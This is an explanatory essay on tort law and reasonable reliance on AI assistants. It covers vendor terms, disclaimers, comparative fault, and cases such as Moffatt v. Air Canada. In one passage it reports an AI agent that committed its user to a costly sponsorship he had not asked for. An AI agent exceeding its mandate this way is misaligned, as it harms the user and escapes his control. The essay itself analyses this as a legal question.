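# When reliance on an AI assistant is reasonable, given the vendor's warnings and usage guidance

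## What does it mean to rely on an AI assistant reasonably?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are conversational systems that answer questions on any subject. Almost half of American adults reported using such chatbots by June 2026 (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, 2026). The systems make mistakes, and their vendors, the companies that develop and offer them, say so. In their usage guidance (terms of use, usage policies, on-screen notices, caveats inside answers, help pages), vendors tell people to check the output and not to treat it as professional advice. When someone acts on a wrong answer and harm follows, that guidance becomes evidence about who should pay and who deserves blame.

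Most such disputes fall under tort law, the part of private law that lets people sue for compensation over a wrong. Much in tort law depends on whether a person's reliance on a statement was reasonable, a word with a more exact meaning in court than in conversation.

### Reliance, trust and doubt

Relying on an answer means letting it affect what one decides or does, including when one does nothing. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, describes relying "in acting or refraining from action", in a passage reprinted in USLegal's *Justifiable Reliance Law and Legal Definition*. Someone who stays at home after reading that a chest pain is probably muscular has relied on the answer as fully as someone who takes a tablet because an answer recommended it.

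Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects well of the other party, while reliance is behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or effort, so a user may rely heavily on an assistant while thinking little of it. They study overreliance, which means accepting wrong answers or relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. Researchers can identify overreliance afterwards by comparing what the user accepted with the correct answer, but a court has to ask what the user could have known at the time. So a careful person can overrely in the researchers' sense and still have behaved reasonably.

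Doubt and verification are also distinct. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) defines doubt, which it calls skepticism, as recognising that a response may be inaccurate or need checking. It defines verification as checking the response against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. Suppose a traveller suspects that an answer about visas is out of date, looks for the embassy's page, finds an old copy and books the flight. The traveller has doubted, verified without success, and relied. Most people would judge that traveller more kindly than one who never looked, but experiments seldom record the difference. Of the eighteen studies the paper tabulates, nearly all measure reliance, six examine verification and two examine doubt.

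### Three settings

A wrong answer can lead to a dispute in three settings, and the same answer may be treated differently in each.

In one case, the user is harmed and claims compensation. Suppose Marta asks an assistant whether she can take a cold remedy with her blood-pressure tablets, and it answers yes. She takes both and spends three days in hospital.

In another, the user harms a third party or breaks a rule, and is accountable for it. A caterer asks an assistant whether a bought-in sauce is free of nuts and reads that it is. The caterer serves the sauce at a wedding, and a guest with a nut allergy collapses.

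The remaining setting is a lawsuit in which the vendor defends itself by pointing to what the user did. Marta sues the vendor for the cost of her treatment. The vendor replies that a notice under the chat box told her to check important information, and that she would have found a warning in the leaflet in the packet.

Marta's claim concerns what she has to prove about the event, while the vendor's defence concerns what it can hold against her. Marta accepted the terms and could see the notice, but the guest had no chance to do either. Guidance that might weaken Marta's claim is therefore a poor answer to the guest's, whether the guest sues the caterer or the vendor. A case may also involve a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or provides it to its customers, staff or patients. If the caterer had asked a wholesaler's chatbot the same question, the wholesaler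 would be a deployer.

### Reasonable and justifiable reliance

Courts usually judge conduct by asking what a reasonable person, someone of ordinary care, would have done in the same circumstances. Good intentions count for little. In the Harvard Law School interview *John Goldberg on Inexcusable Wrongs, Torts and Private Law*, Goldberg describes a driver who is determined to be careful and usually is, but who can still be liable if one mistake injures someone. By analogy, reliance on an AI assistant's answer is reasonable if a careful person in the user's position could have relied on it. That depends partly on what was at stake, how easy the answer was to check, and whether anything about it was odd.

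American fraud law traditionally used a more forgiving test called justifiable reliance. The leading account is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Field v. Mans* (1995). The Fields had sold land to a company that Philip Mans controlled, on terms that required their consent to any transfer. Mans wrote asking them to waive that requirement, without telling them that the company had already transferred the land. A bankruptcy court held that the Fields' reliance was not reasonable because a reasonable person would have checked for a transfer. The Supreme Court rejected that test. Justifiable reliance depends on the particular person's capacity and knowledge, and the victim has to investigate only after discovering a warning sign, or if the falsehood would be apparent to that person at a glance. Of the 46 states that had taken a position by 1978, the Court counted 36 that used an intermediate standard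 of this sort, five that required reasonable reliance, and five that asked only whether the victim had in fact relied.

The Court wrote that "naifs may recover", but it added that the individual standard can also count against people who know more. A pharmacist who asked Marta's question would be held to what a pharmacist knows.

Courts have since blurred the line between the tests. Klein, in *Comparative Fault and Fraud*, cites courts that use the two words interchangeably. Gergen (2018), in *A Wrong Turn in the Law of Deceit*, argues that American courts have largely converted the forgiving test into the strict one, so that a fraudster can escape liability by showing that a reasonable person would have seen through the lie. Gergen notes that in England the victim's foolishness is no defence to deceit. The forgiving test still survives in America, though. In the Delaware Supreme Court's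 *Paragon Metals Holdings LLC v. Smith* (2026), investors had paid $100 million for a car-parts maker after spending $1 million on their own inquiries. They had missed several red flags, including an unread email that mentioned the lost business. The trial judge thought them wilfully blind. The higher court reversed because the seller had lied in the contract and had hidden the truth when the investors asked. It placed the limit of acceptable reliance "somewhere between actual knowledge and negligence", and used both "justified" and "reasonable" to describe the investors' reliance.

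All of these cases involve a liar. In *Field v. Mans* the Court justified its leniency towards the victim partly on the ground that a debtor who commits fraud has a weaker claim to consideration. When an assistant gives Marta a wrong answer, ordinarily nobody knew it was false. Without fraud, much of the reason for forgiving a careless listener is gone, so a user who wants compensation should expect a court to apply the stricter test.

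### Negligence, strict liability and comparative fault

Negligence is harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care one owed them. American courts generally require a duty, a breach of it, factual causation, a sufficient legal connection between the breach and the injury, and actual damage. To teach the idea to laypeople, Nguyen and colleagues turned the second, third and fourth of these into plain questions. Would a person exercising reasonable care have acted this way? Would the harm have happened anyway? Could one have foreseen it?

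The duty of care determines who may complain. Its classic statement in English law comes from *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises the rule as requiring people to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injury to their "neighbours", meaning those whom their conduct closely affects. A wedding guest is plainly the caterer's neighbour. The law is much less settled on whether a vendor owes a similar duty to each of its users, on every subject they may raise.

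Under strict product liability, a producer pays for an injury caused by a defect in its product, even if it took every precaution. A long-standing argument for the rule is that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost over all its customers, which an injured person cannot do. The European Union applies strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, but no American jurisdiction has enacted such a rule for AI, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Claimants in the United States have still pleaded strict liability in AI cases. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses one example, a Texas suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies.

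Comparative fault applies once somebody is liable. It reduces a claimant's compensation by the claimant's share of the blame. Some states add a cut-off, and a few keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault by the claimant defeats the claim. In 2006 Klein counted four such states and the District of Columbia. For a loss of $100,000, the rules work out as follows.

| Claimant's share of fault | Comparative fault | Comparative fault with a 50% bar | Contributory negligence |
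|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $99,000 | $99,000 | nothing |
| 30% | $70,000 | $70,000 | nothing |
| 50% | $50,000 | nothing | nothing |

The outcome therefore depends heavily on when a court considers the user's carelessness. In fraud, claimants must prove that their reliance was acceptable, and they usually recover nothing if they can't. Klein considers this rule a relic and would have juries compare the two sides' conduct instead. In negligence, by contrast, the California Supreme Court held in *Garcia v. Superior Court* (1990) that reasonable reliance is not an element of the claim, and that the claimant's own conduct counts, if at all, as contributory or comparative fault. The court discussed a welder who tried to strike an arc on a tank of flammable liquid because a company president had assured him that it had been cleaned out. On the court's reasoning, the welder's failure to check the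 tank could reduce his compensation without defeating his claim at the outset. The same rule would apply to Marta's failure to read the leaflet if she sued in negligence.

An AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear a share of fault, so any blame people would assign to it must go to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases and divide fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. They then explained that the system could bear none and had the participants divide fault again. Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both of their cases, 69 had blamed the AI in at least one. In 71 of the 97 allocations that blamed it, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. This count overstates the shift, because scaling the remaining shares up to 100% raises all of them. In 26 of 95 allocations, the victim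 or the user still took on more blame than scaling alone would give them, and a victim's compensation falls as their share of the blame rises.

### Justification, excuse and a smaller share of the loss

"It wasn't her fault" can mean several things, two of which Austin (1961) distinguished in *A Plea for Excuses*. A justification denies that the act was wrong, while an excuse concedes that it was wrong but denies that the person was responsible. If the assistant correctly told the caterer that the sauce was safe, she needs no excuse for serving it. If the answer was false, serving the sauce was wrong, and she needs an excuse to avoid blame.

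Philosophers disagree about how to classify her case. Baron, in *Justifications and excuses*, asks in particular whether someone who acts on a reasonable but mistaken belief has a justification or only an excuse. One could say that the caterer acted rightly given what she knew, or that she did wrong, since a guest is in hospital, but her ignorance clears her of blame. The second description fits ordinary speech better and accounts for the guest's injury.

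The classification matters in practice because institutions treat excuses differently. Criminal law accepts some, such as duress, and everyday morality accepts many. *Inexcusable Wrongs* (Goldberg, 2015) argues that tort law rarely accepts them, and defends this on the ground that tort leaves the victim to decide whether to credit a wrongdoer's explanation. A judge therefore may not forgive the caterer on the guest's behalf, though the guest may choose to. In a negligence suit, the caterer gains little by asking for understanding. She has to argue that relying on the answer met the standard of reasonable care, which would mean she was not negligent. An employer or a licensing board might accept the same facts as an excuse.

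If a jury puts 30% of the fault on Marta, it is dividing the hospital bill between her and the vendor. It has not found that she wronged anyone or cleared the vendor, and she can deserve sympathy while still bearing part of the cost.

### Why an assistant is harder than a drill or a drug

Some of courts' long experience with tools and medicines applies to AI assistants. But a drill has few uses, and a drug comes with a list of conditions and doses, so the manufacturer can study those uses and a court can ask whether the customer kept to them. An assistant has no single intended use. People can ask it for a limerick or about drug interactions, and competence at one shows little about competence at the other. Ibrahim and colleagues write that this generality can foster an "illusion of universal competence" that hides the assistant's weak spots.

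The relevant law can change with how the assistant is used. When the user controls a tool step by step, Yao would apply the ordinary law of defective products and warnings. When the user acts on the system's recommendations, Yao looks instead to negligent misrepresentation and professional malpractice. A single conversation can move from one kind of use to the other. Some assistants now also act for their users, who then have no answer to check beforehand. Yao cites a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos and woke to find that it had agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs.

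Errors are also hard to see. A worn drill bit smokes, and a patient may notice that a tablet is the wrong colour, but a fabricated answer is written in the same fluent and often confident prose as a correct one. Users therefore have little besides prior knowledge of the subject to prompt a check, and they often ask an assistant because they lack that knowledge.

The guidance has to cover every use at once, so a general notice, the fixed on-screen warning that applies to every answer, can only warn users that mistakes happen. Blanchard and colleagues observe that such disclaimers tell users that any response may need checking without specifying which ones do. The leaflet in Marta's packet could warn her that the medicine does not mix with her blood-pressure tablets, but the notice under the chat box is the same whether she asks about those tablets or about a film.

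## What do AI companies tell users about relying on their assistants?

Vendors put their usage guidance in half a dozen places, and people see the encouraging material first. Before Marta typed her question about the cold remedy, she had probably seen advertisements for the assistant and accepted its terms without opening them. A short notice appeared under the chat box. The fullest account of the assistant's weaknesses was on a help page she had no particular reason to visit.

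### Advertising and sign-up terms

Microsoft's terms of use for its assistant, Copilot, describe it as "for entertainment purposes only" and tell people not to rely on it for important advice (Microsoft, 2025). In April 2026 the technology site Android Authority compared these terms with Microsoft's advertising, which had presented Copilot as a way to come up with new business strategies. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the terms cover personal use and generally exclude the Microsoft 365 versions that businesses buy. But Microsoft also intends the consumer product for more than entertainment. Its *Transparency Note for Microsoft Copilot (for individuals)* lists research, product comparisons and sending email on the user's behalf among the intended uses (Microsoft, 2026).

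Microsoft now regards the line, which dates from 2023, as outdated, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer*. ITPro reports that the company has confirmed the line needs updating. It is hard to blame users for ignoring an instruction that Microsoft no longer endorses.

Users accept terms like these by using the service. Microsoft applies its terms even to people who never log in. The terms are the most formal layer of guidance, but one of the least visible because nobody has to read them.

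OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026 and cover individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where OpenAI has separate terms. Users agree not to treat output as their "sole source of truth or factual information" or as a substitute for professional advice. They must also evaluate it for accuracy and suitability, "including using human review as appropriate", before they use or share it. OpenAI repeats the warning about sole sources in capitals and adds that any use of outputs is at the user's "sole risk". It caps its liability at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Whether such clauses bind someone who has been harmed is a separate question.

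Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) tell users not to rely on any outputs "without independently confirming their accuracy". They also warn that detail may make an inaccurate answer look accurate, which helps readers who might otherwise take detail as a sign of care. Anthropic says it put its disclaimer of liability in capitals "to make sure that you see it", but the instruction to confirm accuracy is in ordinary type.

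Anthropic goes further on finance and forbids people from using its service to get advice about securities or "other financial products or services". Read literally, this rule would prohibit someone from asking Claude which of two savings accounts to open.

In its additional terms for generative AI, as of July 2025, Google asks people to "use discretion" before relying on content and tells them not to rely on the services for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. Its general terms repeat the warning about professional advice in capitals and add that content on those topics is for "informational purposes only", according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents. Microsoft tells users to check what they get from Copilot before they make decisions or act. So Microsoft expects people to base decisions on Copilot's answers, even though the same document describes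 the product as entertainment.

The differences in wording could matter to Marta. If she had asked a neighbour, a retired nurse, who also thought the combination was safe, she would have had a second source, as OpenAI asks. She could also argue that she had sought independent confirmation, as Anthropic asks. But if her question counts as a request for medical advice, Google would still have told her not to rely on the answer.

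### Usage policies and licensed advice

A usage policy lists what people may not do with a service. Users reach it through a link in the terms, and OpenAI offers a form for anyone who wants to hear about changes. Most of the prohibitions concern misuse such as fraud, weapons and harassment. OpenAI has also used its policy to regulate professional advice, though someone with a question about medication is unlikely to look there.

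On 29 October 2025 OpenAI introduced a single policy for all its products. It prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. The betting platform Kalshi posted that ChatGPT would no longer provide health or legal advice, and The Post Millennial wrongly reported that OpenAI had announced this. techyes' *Chatgpt legal medical advice rumor* recounts that Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, replied that the claim was "not true" and that the clause was not new. The company said that ChatGPT's behaviour "remains unchanged".

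*ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that some lawyers celebrated a supposed ban on ChatGPT giving legal advice. OpenAI had changed only the written rule, and ChatGPT went on drafting contracts for anyone who asked. The lawyers' mistake was understandable, because when a company forbids a use that its product could refuse, people expect the product to refuse it. Brenda Leong, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI intended to "overtly shift" as much responsibility as possible to the user. OpenAI did not answer the outlet's question about its intent. Another lawyer, Oliver Roberts, doubted that the wording would be a sufficient defence, but thought it might let OpenAI countersue a user who accused it of malpractice.

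The 2025 clause was unclear about who counted as providing advice. It might have covered only people who pass an assistant's advice on to a client or patient, or it might also have covered Marta, who wanted advice for herself. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, remove most of that doubt. They now prohibit "building or offering AI tools" that give other people tailored advice of the kind that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The clause covers a clinic that offers its patients a symptom checker, but not a patient who asks ChatGPT about her own symptoms.

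OpenAI now also forbids its users to suggest that the AI holds professional credentials. California has banned similar claims by AI developers and deployers since January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Donelson. OpenAI separately requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine, law, insurance and employment.

Anthropic gives much more detailed rules for using its models in serious matters. Its *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, lists eleven high-risk areas, including medicine, law, finance, housing and employment. In these areas, a qualified person with the authority to change an AI recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before the user gives it to someone who might rely on it or carries out a decision based on it. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output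 in that field, and a licence where the law requires one, and remains responsible for the result. The recipient must also be told that AI was involved. Where a model controls equipment that could injure someone, Anthropic requires a qualified person who can stop it at any time, and safety limits that work independently of the model.

In a 2025 update, Anthropic said these duties applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. They now apply to anyone who uses the products to make a high-risk recommendation, with exceptions for general information, internal drafts and certain decisions wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim.

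It is still unclear what Anthropic expects of a person who asks on her own behalf. Its definition of a medical recommendation includes advice on a treatment's risks but exempts explanations of how a treatment works that do not apply it to "the individual's circumstances". Marta's question, whether she could take a decongestant with her tablets, was about her own circumstances, unlike a general question about whether decongestants raise blood pressure. If the policy governs that exchange, she needed a pharmacist to review the answer before she read it, which would have left her little reason to ask Claude instead of the pharmacist. The more sensible reading is that Anthropic had in mind people who use Claude to advise others.

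The caterer relied on an answer about a sauce's ingredients when serving others, and that put a guest in hospital. Anthropic's extra duties don't cover this use because the ingredients of a sauce are not on the list, though they do cover a landlord who ranks rental applications with Claude.

Vendors also rely on deployers to warn users. A 2025 version of Anthropic's business terms requires customers to tell their own users not to rely on factual statements in outputs without checking them independently. If the caterer had consulted a wholesaler's chatbot built on Claude under those terms, the wholesaler's contract with Anthropic would have required it to warn her, but whether she saw a warning would have depended on the wholesaler.

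### Notices and caveats in the chat window

The general notice is the only guidance that stays in view while someone uses the assistant. It is usually a sentence or two in plain language, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Microsoft says it gives Copilot users the same reminder through the interface.

A caveat inside an answer can be more exact. An assistant could tell Marta that some cold remedies raise blood pressure and that she should show the packet to a pharmacist. She would read this when she needed it, but the vendor's terms do not promise that the model will include such a caveat.

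By 2025, AI models rarely included standard medical disclaimers in their answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images (500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs). They searched the outputs for phrases that disclaimed medical authority. The share of outputs with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for the images.

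Vendors have since replaced the models behind those figures, and a count of phrases cannot show whether the disclaimers were attached to the answers that needed them. A disclaimer on a correct answer about vitamin C, for example, is of little use. Even so, the fall was too large to be explained by chance changes in wording. The advice not to treat an assistant as a doctor almost vanished from the answers but remained in the vendors' terms, where few people would see it.

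In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people interact with AI and had no part in the count, suggested a commercial motive for dropping disclaimers. He said that dropping them makes people worry less about false medical advice, and "it's increasing the usage". He is an outsider guessing at the companies' motives. A vendor might also have removed the disclaimers because users found them tiresome, or because the models had improved.

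### Help pages and the new health products

Help pages contain some of the most useful guidance, for readers who find them. In its transparency note, Microsoft discloses that Copilot performed best in English at release, that accents and background noise may affect voice conversations, and that an answer may misrepresent a reliable web page that it cites. The last warning is useful to anyone who treats a link under an answer as proof. Vendors also publish system cards, which are technical reports on how they tested a new model and where it failed. These are written mainly for specialists, and ordinary users are unlikely to read them.

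The gap between how companies promote their assistants and what their terms say is widest in health. Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* invites US subscribers to discuss "what your symptoms might mean" and their lab results. For more personal answers, they can connect wearables, as well as medical records through a network of more than 50,000 US healthcare providers. Microsoft says Copilot Health prioritises credible health organisations and sometimes shows material from Harvard Health. But a box near the top of the page states that the service "is not intended to diagnose or treat medical conditions" and does not replace professional advice.

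One can reconcile the two with some effort. Explaining what a high potassium reading can indicate is different from diagnosing kidney disease, and a patient who understands the reading will have a better conversation with her doctor, which is the use Microsoft recommends. But a person who hands over her records and asks what her symptoms might mean is asking for something very close to a diagnosis. Microsoft also advises her to consult a professional if an answer differs from what a healthcare provider told her, which helps only if she has already seen a provider about the problem.

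Lanphear, a Reed Smith lawyer who writes for the defence side of product litigation, describes another large AI company's 2026 feature that reviews users' medical records and takes questions about symptoms, medications and lab results. Like Microsoft, the company calls its feature "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Lanphear expects claimants to argue that the design invites the use that the disclaimer rules out. The law on warnings determines how much promotion can weaken a warning.

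OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contain a similar tension for professionals. The company says it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating health conditions, but the same document has rules for ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for medical organisations. Clinicians who use it should "always verify" the information and exercise independent judgment in decisions about a patient, "without relying primarily or solely on the output". These rules make sense only if clinicians use the product while they diagnose and treat people. OpenAI probably means that the output should inform a clinician's decision and never replace it, but readers have to infer this from the two provisions.

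### Can a user comply?

Vendors tell users what to do in some of their guidance and only state a risk in the rest. Users can't obey or disobey a statement of risk, so a vendor that blames a user for ignoring its guidance has to identify something the user should have done.

| Guidance | What a user would have to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: output "may not always be accurate" | Nothing; it states a risk |
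| Microsoft: Copilot can make mistakes | Nothing; it states a risk |
| Google: "use discretion" | No particular act |
| OpenAI: not as a "sole source of truth" | Consult something else as well |
| OpenAI: human review "as appropriate" | Sometimes have a person look at it |
| Microsoft: check before deciding or acting | Check every answer that affects a decision |
| Anthropic: no reliance without independent confirmation | Confirm every answer before relying on it |
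| Google: no reliance for professional advice | Refrain, on medical, legal, financial and similar questions |
| Anthropic: qualified review of high-risk recommendations | Get a person with relevant training to approve the advice before passing it on |
| OpenAI: no analysis of ECG waveforms with ChatGPT for Healthcare | Refrain from one specific use |

The instructions get more specific further down the table. The most specific ones concern professionals and deployers, while ordinary users mostly get general ones.

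OpenAI's clause about sole sources is easy to satisfy and offers little protection. Marta could have satisfied it by asking her sister or a second AI assistant, even if neither knew much about blood pressure. OpenAI does not require the other source to be good, or even to agree with the first assistant. But Marta acted on the answer alone, which the clause plainly rules out, so it counts somewhat against her.

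"As appropriate" doesn't specify who should review the answer or when. Marta's own reading of the answer could count as human review. If OpenAI means review by a pharmacist, she would have had to recognise that her question called for one. To do that, she needed to know whether the combination was dangerous, which is what she was asking the assistant. Anthropic avoids this problem in its usage policy by defining the qualified person, but it does so for people who advise others.

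Anthropic's consumer terms have the opposite fault. Read literally, they are broken by everyone who relies on a wrong answer, because nobody can confirm the accuracy of a false answer. That includes the traveller who looked for the embassy's page and found an old copy. A court might read the clause as requiring only a reasonable attempt at confirmation, which the traveller made, but Anthropic's wording does not mention an attempt.

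Other clauses are broader than the companies can have intended. When output concerns a particular individual, OpenAI forbids every use of it that might affect him or her legally or materially. Its examples, such as hiring and credit decisions, suggest that OpenAI was thinking of people who judge others. But the rule as written also covers someone who gets a job after ChatGPT improves her CV, since she has used output about herself and benefited materially. For its financial products, OpenAI asks users to exercise "independent professional judgment" before relying on the information, which an amateur investor cannot do.

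Compliance is harder still when the assistant acts on the user's behalf. OpenAI holds users responsible for what its agents do and asks them for oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including reviewing the agent's actions and communications. The man whose agent committed him to a Davos sponsorship overnight would have had to stay awake to supervise it, or forbid it to agree to anything without asking him. That limit would have been easy to set, but only if he had foreseen that an agent looking for a speaking slot might buy one.

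## When may a person rely on what an AI system told them?

A user who ignored the usage guidance, or had no way to follow it, may still have relied reasonably on the answer, because the guidance is only part of the evidence. Judges have long decided when people may rely on sellers, bankers and surveyors, but they have little experience with AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled. In 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement.

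### The elements of the claim

Negligent misrepresentation compensates people who lose something by acting on a false statement that somebody made carelessly. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) sets out what a claimant in Canada has to prove:

1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. The defendant made it negligently.
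4. The claimant reasonably relied on it.
5. The reliance caused a loss.

American courts often start from section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the Supreme Court of Florida quoted and adopted in *Gilchrist Timber v. ITT Rayonier, Inc* (1997). It applies to people who supply false information in the course of business, or in a transaction in which they have a financial interest, "for the guidance of others in their business transactions". If they failed to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating the information, they are liable for money that others lose by justifiably relying on it. But they are liable only to the person or limited group they meant to guide, or knew that the recipient meant to guide, and only for losses from the transaction they had in mind or a similar one.

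These limits are easier to apply to a surveyor than to an AI vendor. A surveyor knows who will read the report and which building they may buy, whereas a vendor offers its assistant to almost anyone and doesn't know that a particular user is about to lease a warehouse because of an answer. The user could argue that she typed the lease details into the chat and that the vendor built the assistant to respond to such details. It is an open question whether that gives the vendor the knowledge that section 552 requires.

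Section 552 covers financial loss in business dealings, so it would not help Marta with her hospital bill. Section 311 of the same Restatement covers physical harm from negligently given information. It also refers to reasonable reliance, but *Garcia* shows that California does not make that an element of the claim.

### When does a listener have to check?

In *Field v. Mans*, the U.S. Supreme Court drew its forgiving rule for fraud victims from two sections of the Restatement and illustrated them with the Restatement's own examples. Under section 540, a buyer may rely on a seller's statement that no debts are secured on the land, even if the register of deeds' office is across the street.

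Section 541 denies a claim to anyone who ignores an obvious falsehood, such as a buyer who inspects a one-eyed horse and accepts it as "sound". But the Restatement adds that a defect any experienced horseman would notice may not be obvious to a person who knows nothing about horses. The Court suggested that one such defect might be long teeth, a sign of age, in a horse sold as young. A false answer from an AI assistant is usually closer to this second kind of defect, which an expert would notice but a novice might miss.

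*Gilchrist Timber* shows how much of this leniency remains when nobody lied. Gilchrist bought 22,641 acres of timberland from ITT Rayonier, planning to cut the timber and sell some of the land for housing. ITT had given it a year-old appraisal that listed the zoning as agricultural, which would have allowed homes, but the actual zoning prohibited them on most of the land. A jury found for Gilchrist, but the federal trial judge overrode the verdict. The appeal court then asked Florida's highest court whether a buyer could recover for an innocent but careless error that an investigation would have revealed.

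The Supreme Court of Florida said yes, but held that the buyer's own negligence could reduce the award. It refused to extend the fraud rule because "negligence is less objectionable than fraud". Gilchrist had objected that recipients would then have to verify everything they heard. The court replied that they need to investigate only what a reasonable person in their position would. With so much established timberland at stake, ITT could fairly argue that Gilchrist should have mentioned its housing plans and checked the zoning. The court left it to a jury to divide the fault.

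Section 552A of the Restatement already allowed a defendant to raise the recipient's negligence. The Florida court counted at least thirteen states that compared the two sides' fault in such cases and five that did not. The court did not explain how reliance can be justifiable, as section 552 requires, and also negligent. One workable reading is that relying on an obvious falsehood defeats the claim, while skipping a sensible check only reduces the award. On that reading, Marta would lose part of her compensation for not opening the leaflet.

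The speaker also has to take more care as the stakes rise. In *Robinson v. Poudre Valley Federal Credit Union* (1982), a Colorado appeals court weighed the use a customer would make of the information against the size and likelihood of the loss if it was wrong. The court upheld a finding that the credit union was negligent in not disclosing its limited experience with out-of-state dealers or the dangers of the customer's chosen payment method. A vendor can therefore improve its legal position by disclosing its assistant's weaknesses, but a notice that the assistant "can make mistakes" discloses much less than the credit union should have disclosed.

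### Disclaimers in English law

English law came to allow claims for careless statements through *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), a case the defendant won because of its disclaimer. Easipower had placed a large order through the advertising firm Hedley Byrne, which asked its own bank to find out whether Easipower could pay. Easipower's bank, Heller & Partners, replied free of charge that the company was "considered good for its ordinary business engagements", in a letter headed "without responsibility on the part of this bank". Easipower went into liquidation, and Hedley Byrne lost £17,000.

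The House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted that a person who gives information or advice can owe a duty of care without a contract. *Banker's Liability for Negligent Reference* reprints a passage in which one of the judges described this as a responsibility that someone has "voluntarily accepted or undertaken". Heller had refused that responsibility in the heading of its letter, so the bank owed no duty, however carelessly it had written the reference.

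In Hedley Byrne v Heller, Heller avoided liability by disclaiming responsibility on the same sheet of paper as its statement. An AI vendor would like the same result, but "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warns of a risk and does not specify who bears it. OpenAI's "sole risk" clause is closer to Heller's wording, but it is in the terms, separate from the answer.

The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 subjects many disclaimers by businesses to a test of reasonableness. Defendants then argued that a disclaimer like Heller's stopped any duty from arising, so there was no liability to exclude and the Act did not apply. Estates Gazette summarises an appeal ruling that accepted this argument in a dispute over a mortgage valuation.

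The House of Lords rejected a surveyors' disclaimer in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990). The surveyors had valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and failed to notice that a chimney had lost its support. The buyer relied on their report, and the chimney later collapsed. The Lords held that the disclaimer had to be fair and reasonable, and was not. Lord Griffiths asked whether the two sides had equal bargaining power, whether the buyer could practicably have obtained advice elsewhere, how difficult the surveyors' task was, and which side could better bear or insure against the loss.

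When a court applies these questions to an assistant, only some of the answers favour the user. She cannot negotiate the vendor's terms, and the vendor can bear a loss more easily. But a pharmacist might answer Marta's question for free, whereas the house buyer would have had to pay a good deal for a second survey. The surveyors also had only one ordinary house to inspect, while an assistant takes questions on every subject. A court could therefore find a disclaimer reasonable for a trivia question but not for a service that the vendor promotes for understanding symptoms. But a business in the United Kingdom cannot use any notice to exclude its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

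### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that Air Canada did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt also phoned the airline and learned from an employee that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned whether customers could apply after travelling.

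Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for $845.38. Moffatt applied for the reduction on 17 November, and months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, then claimed $880 in the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia.

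Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, thought this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether a customer read it on a fixed page or in a chat.

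The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot" or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know that the page was accurate and the chatbot was not.

This is a little generous to Moffatt. The link was in the reply, and many people would trust a page devoted to the policy over a few lines in a chat window. But Air Canada had published both versions, and correcting its chatbot would take far less effort than having every customer check it.

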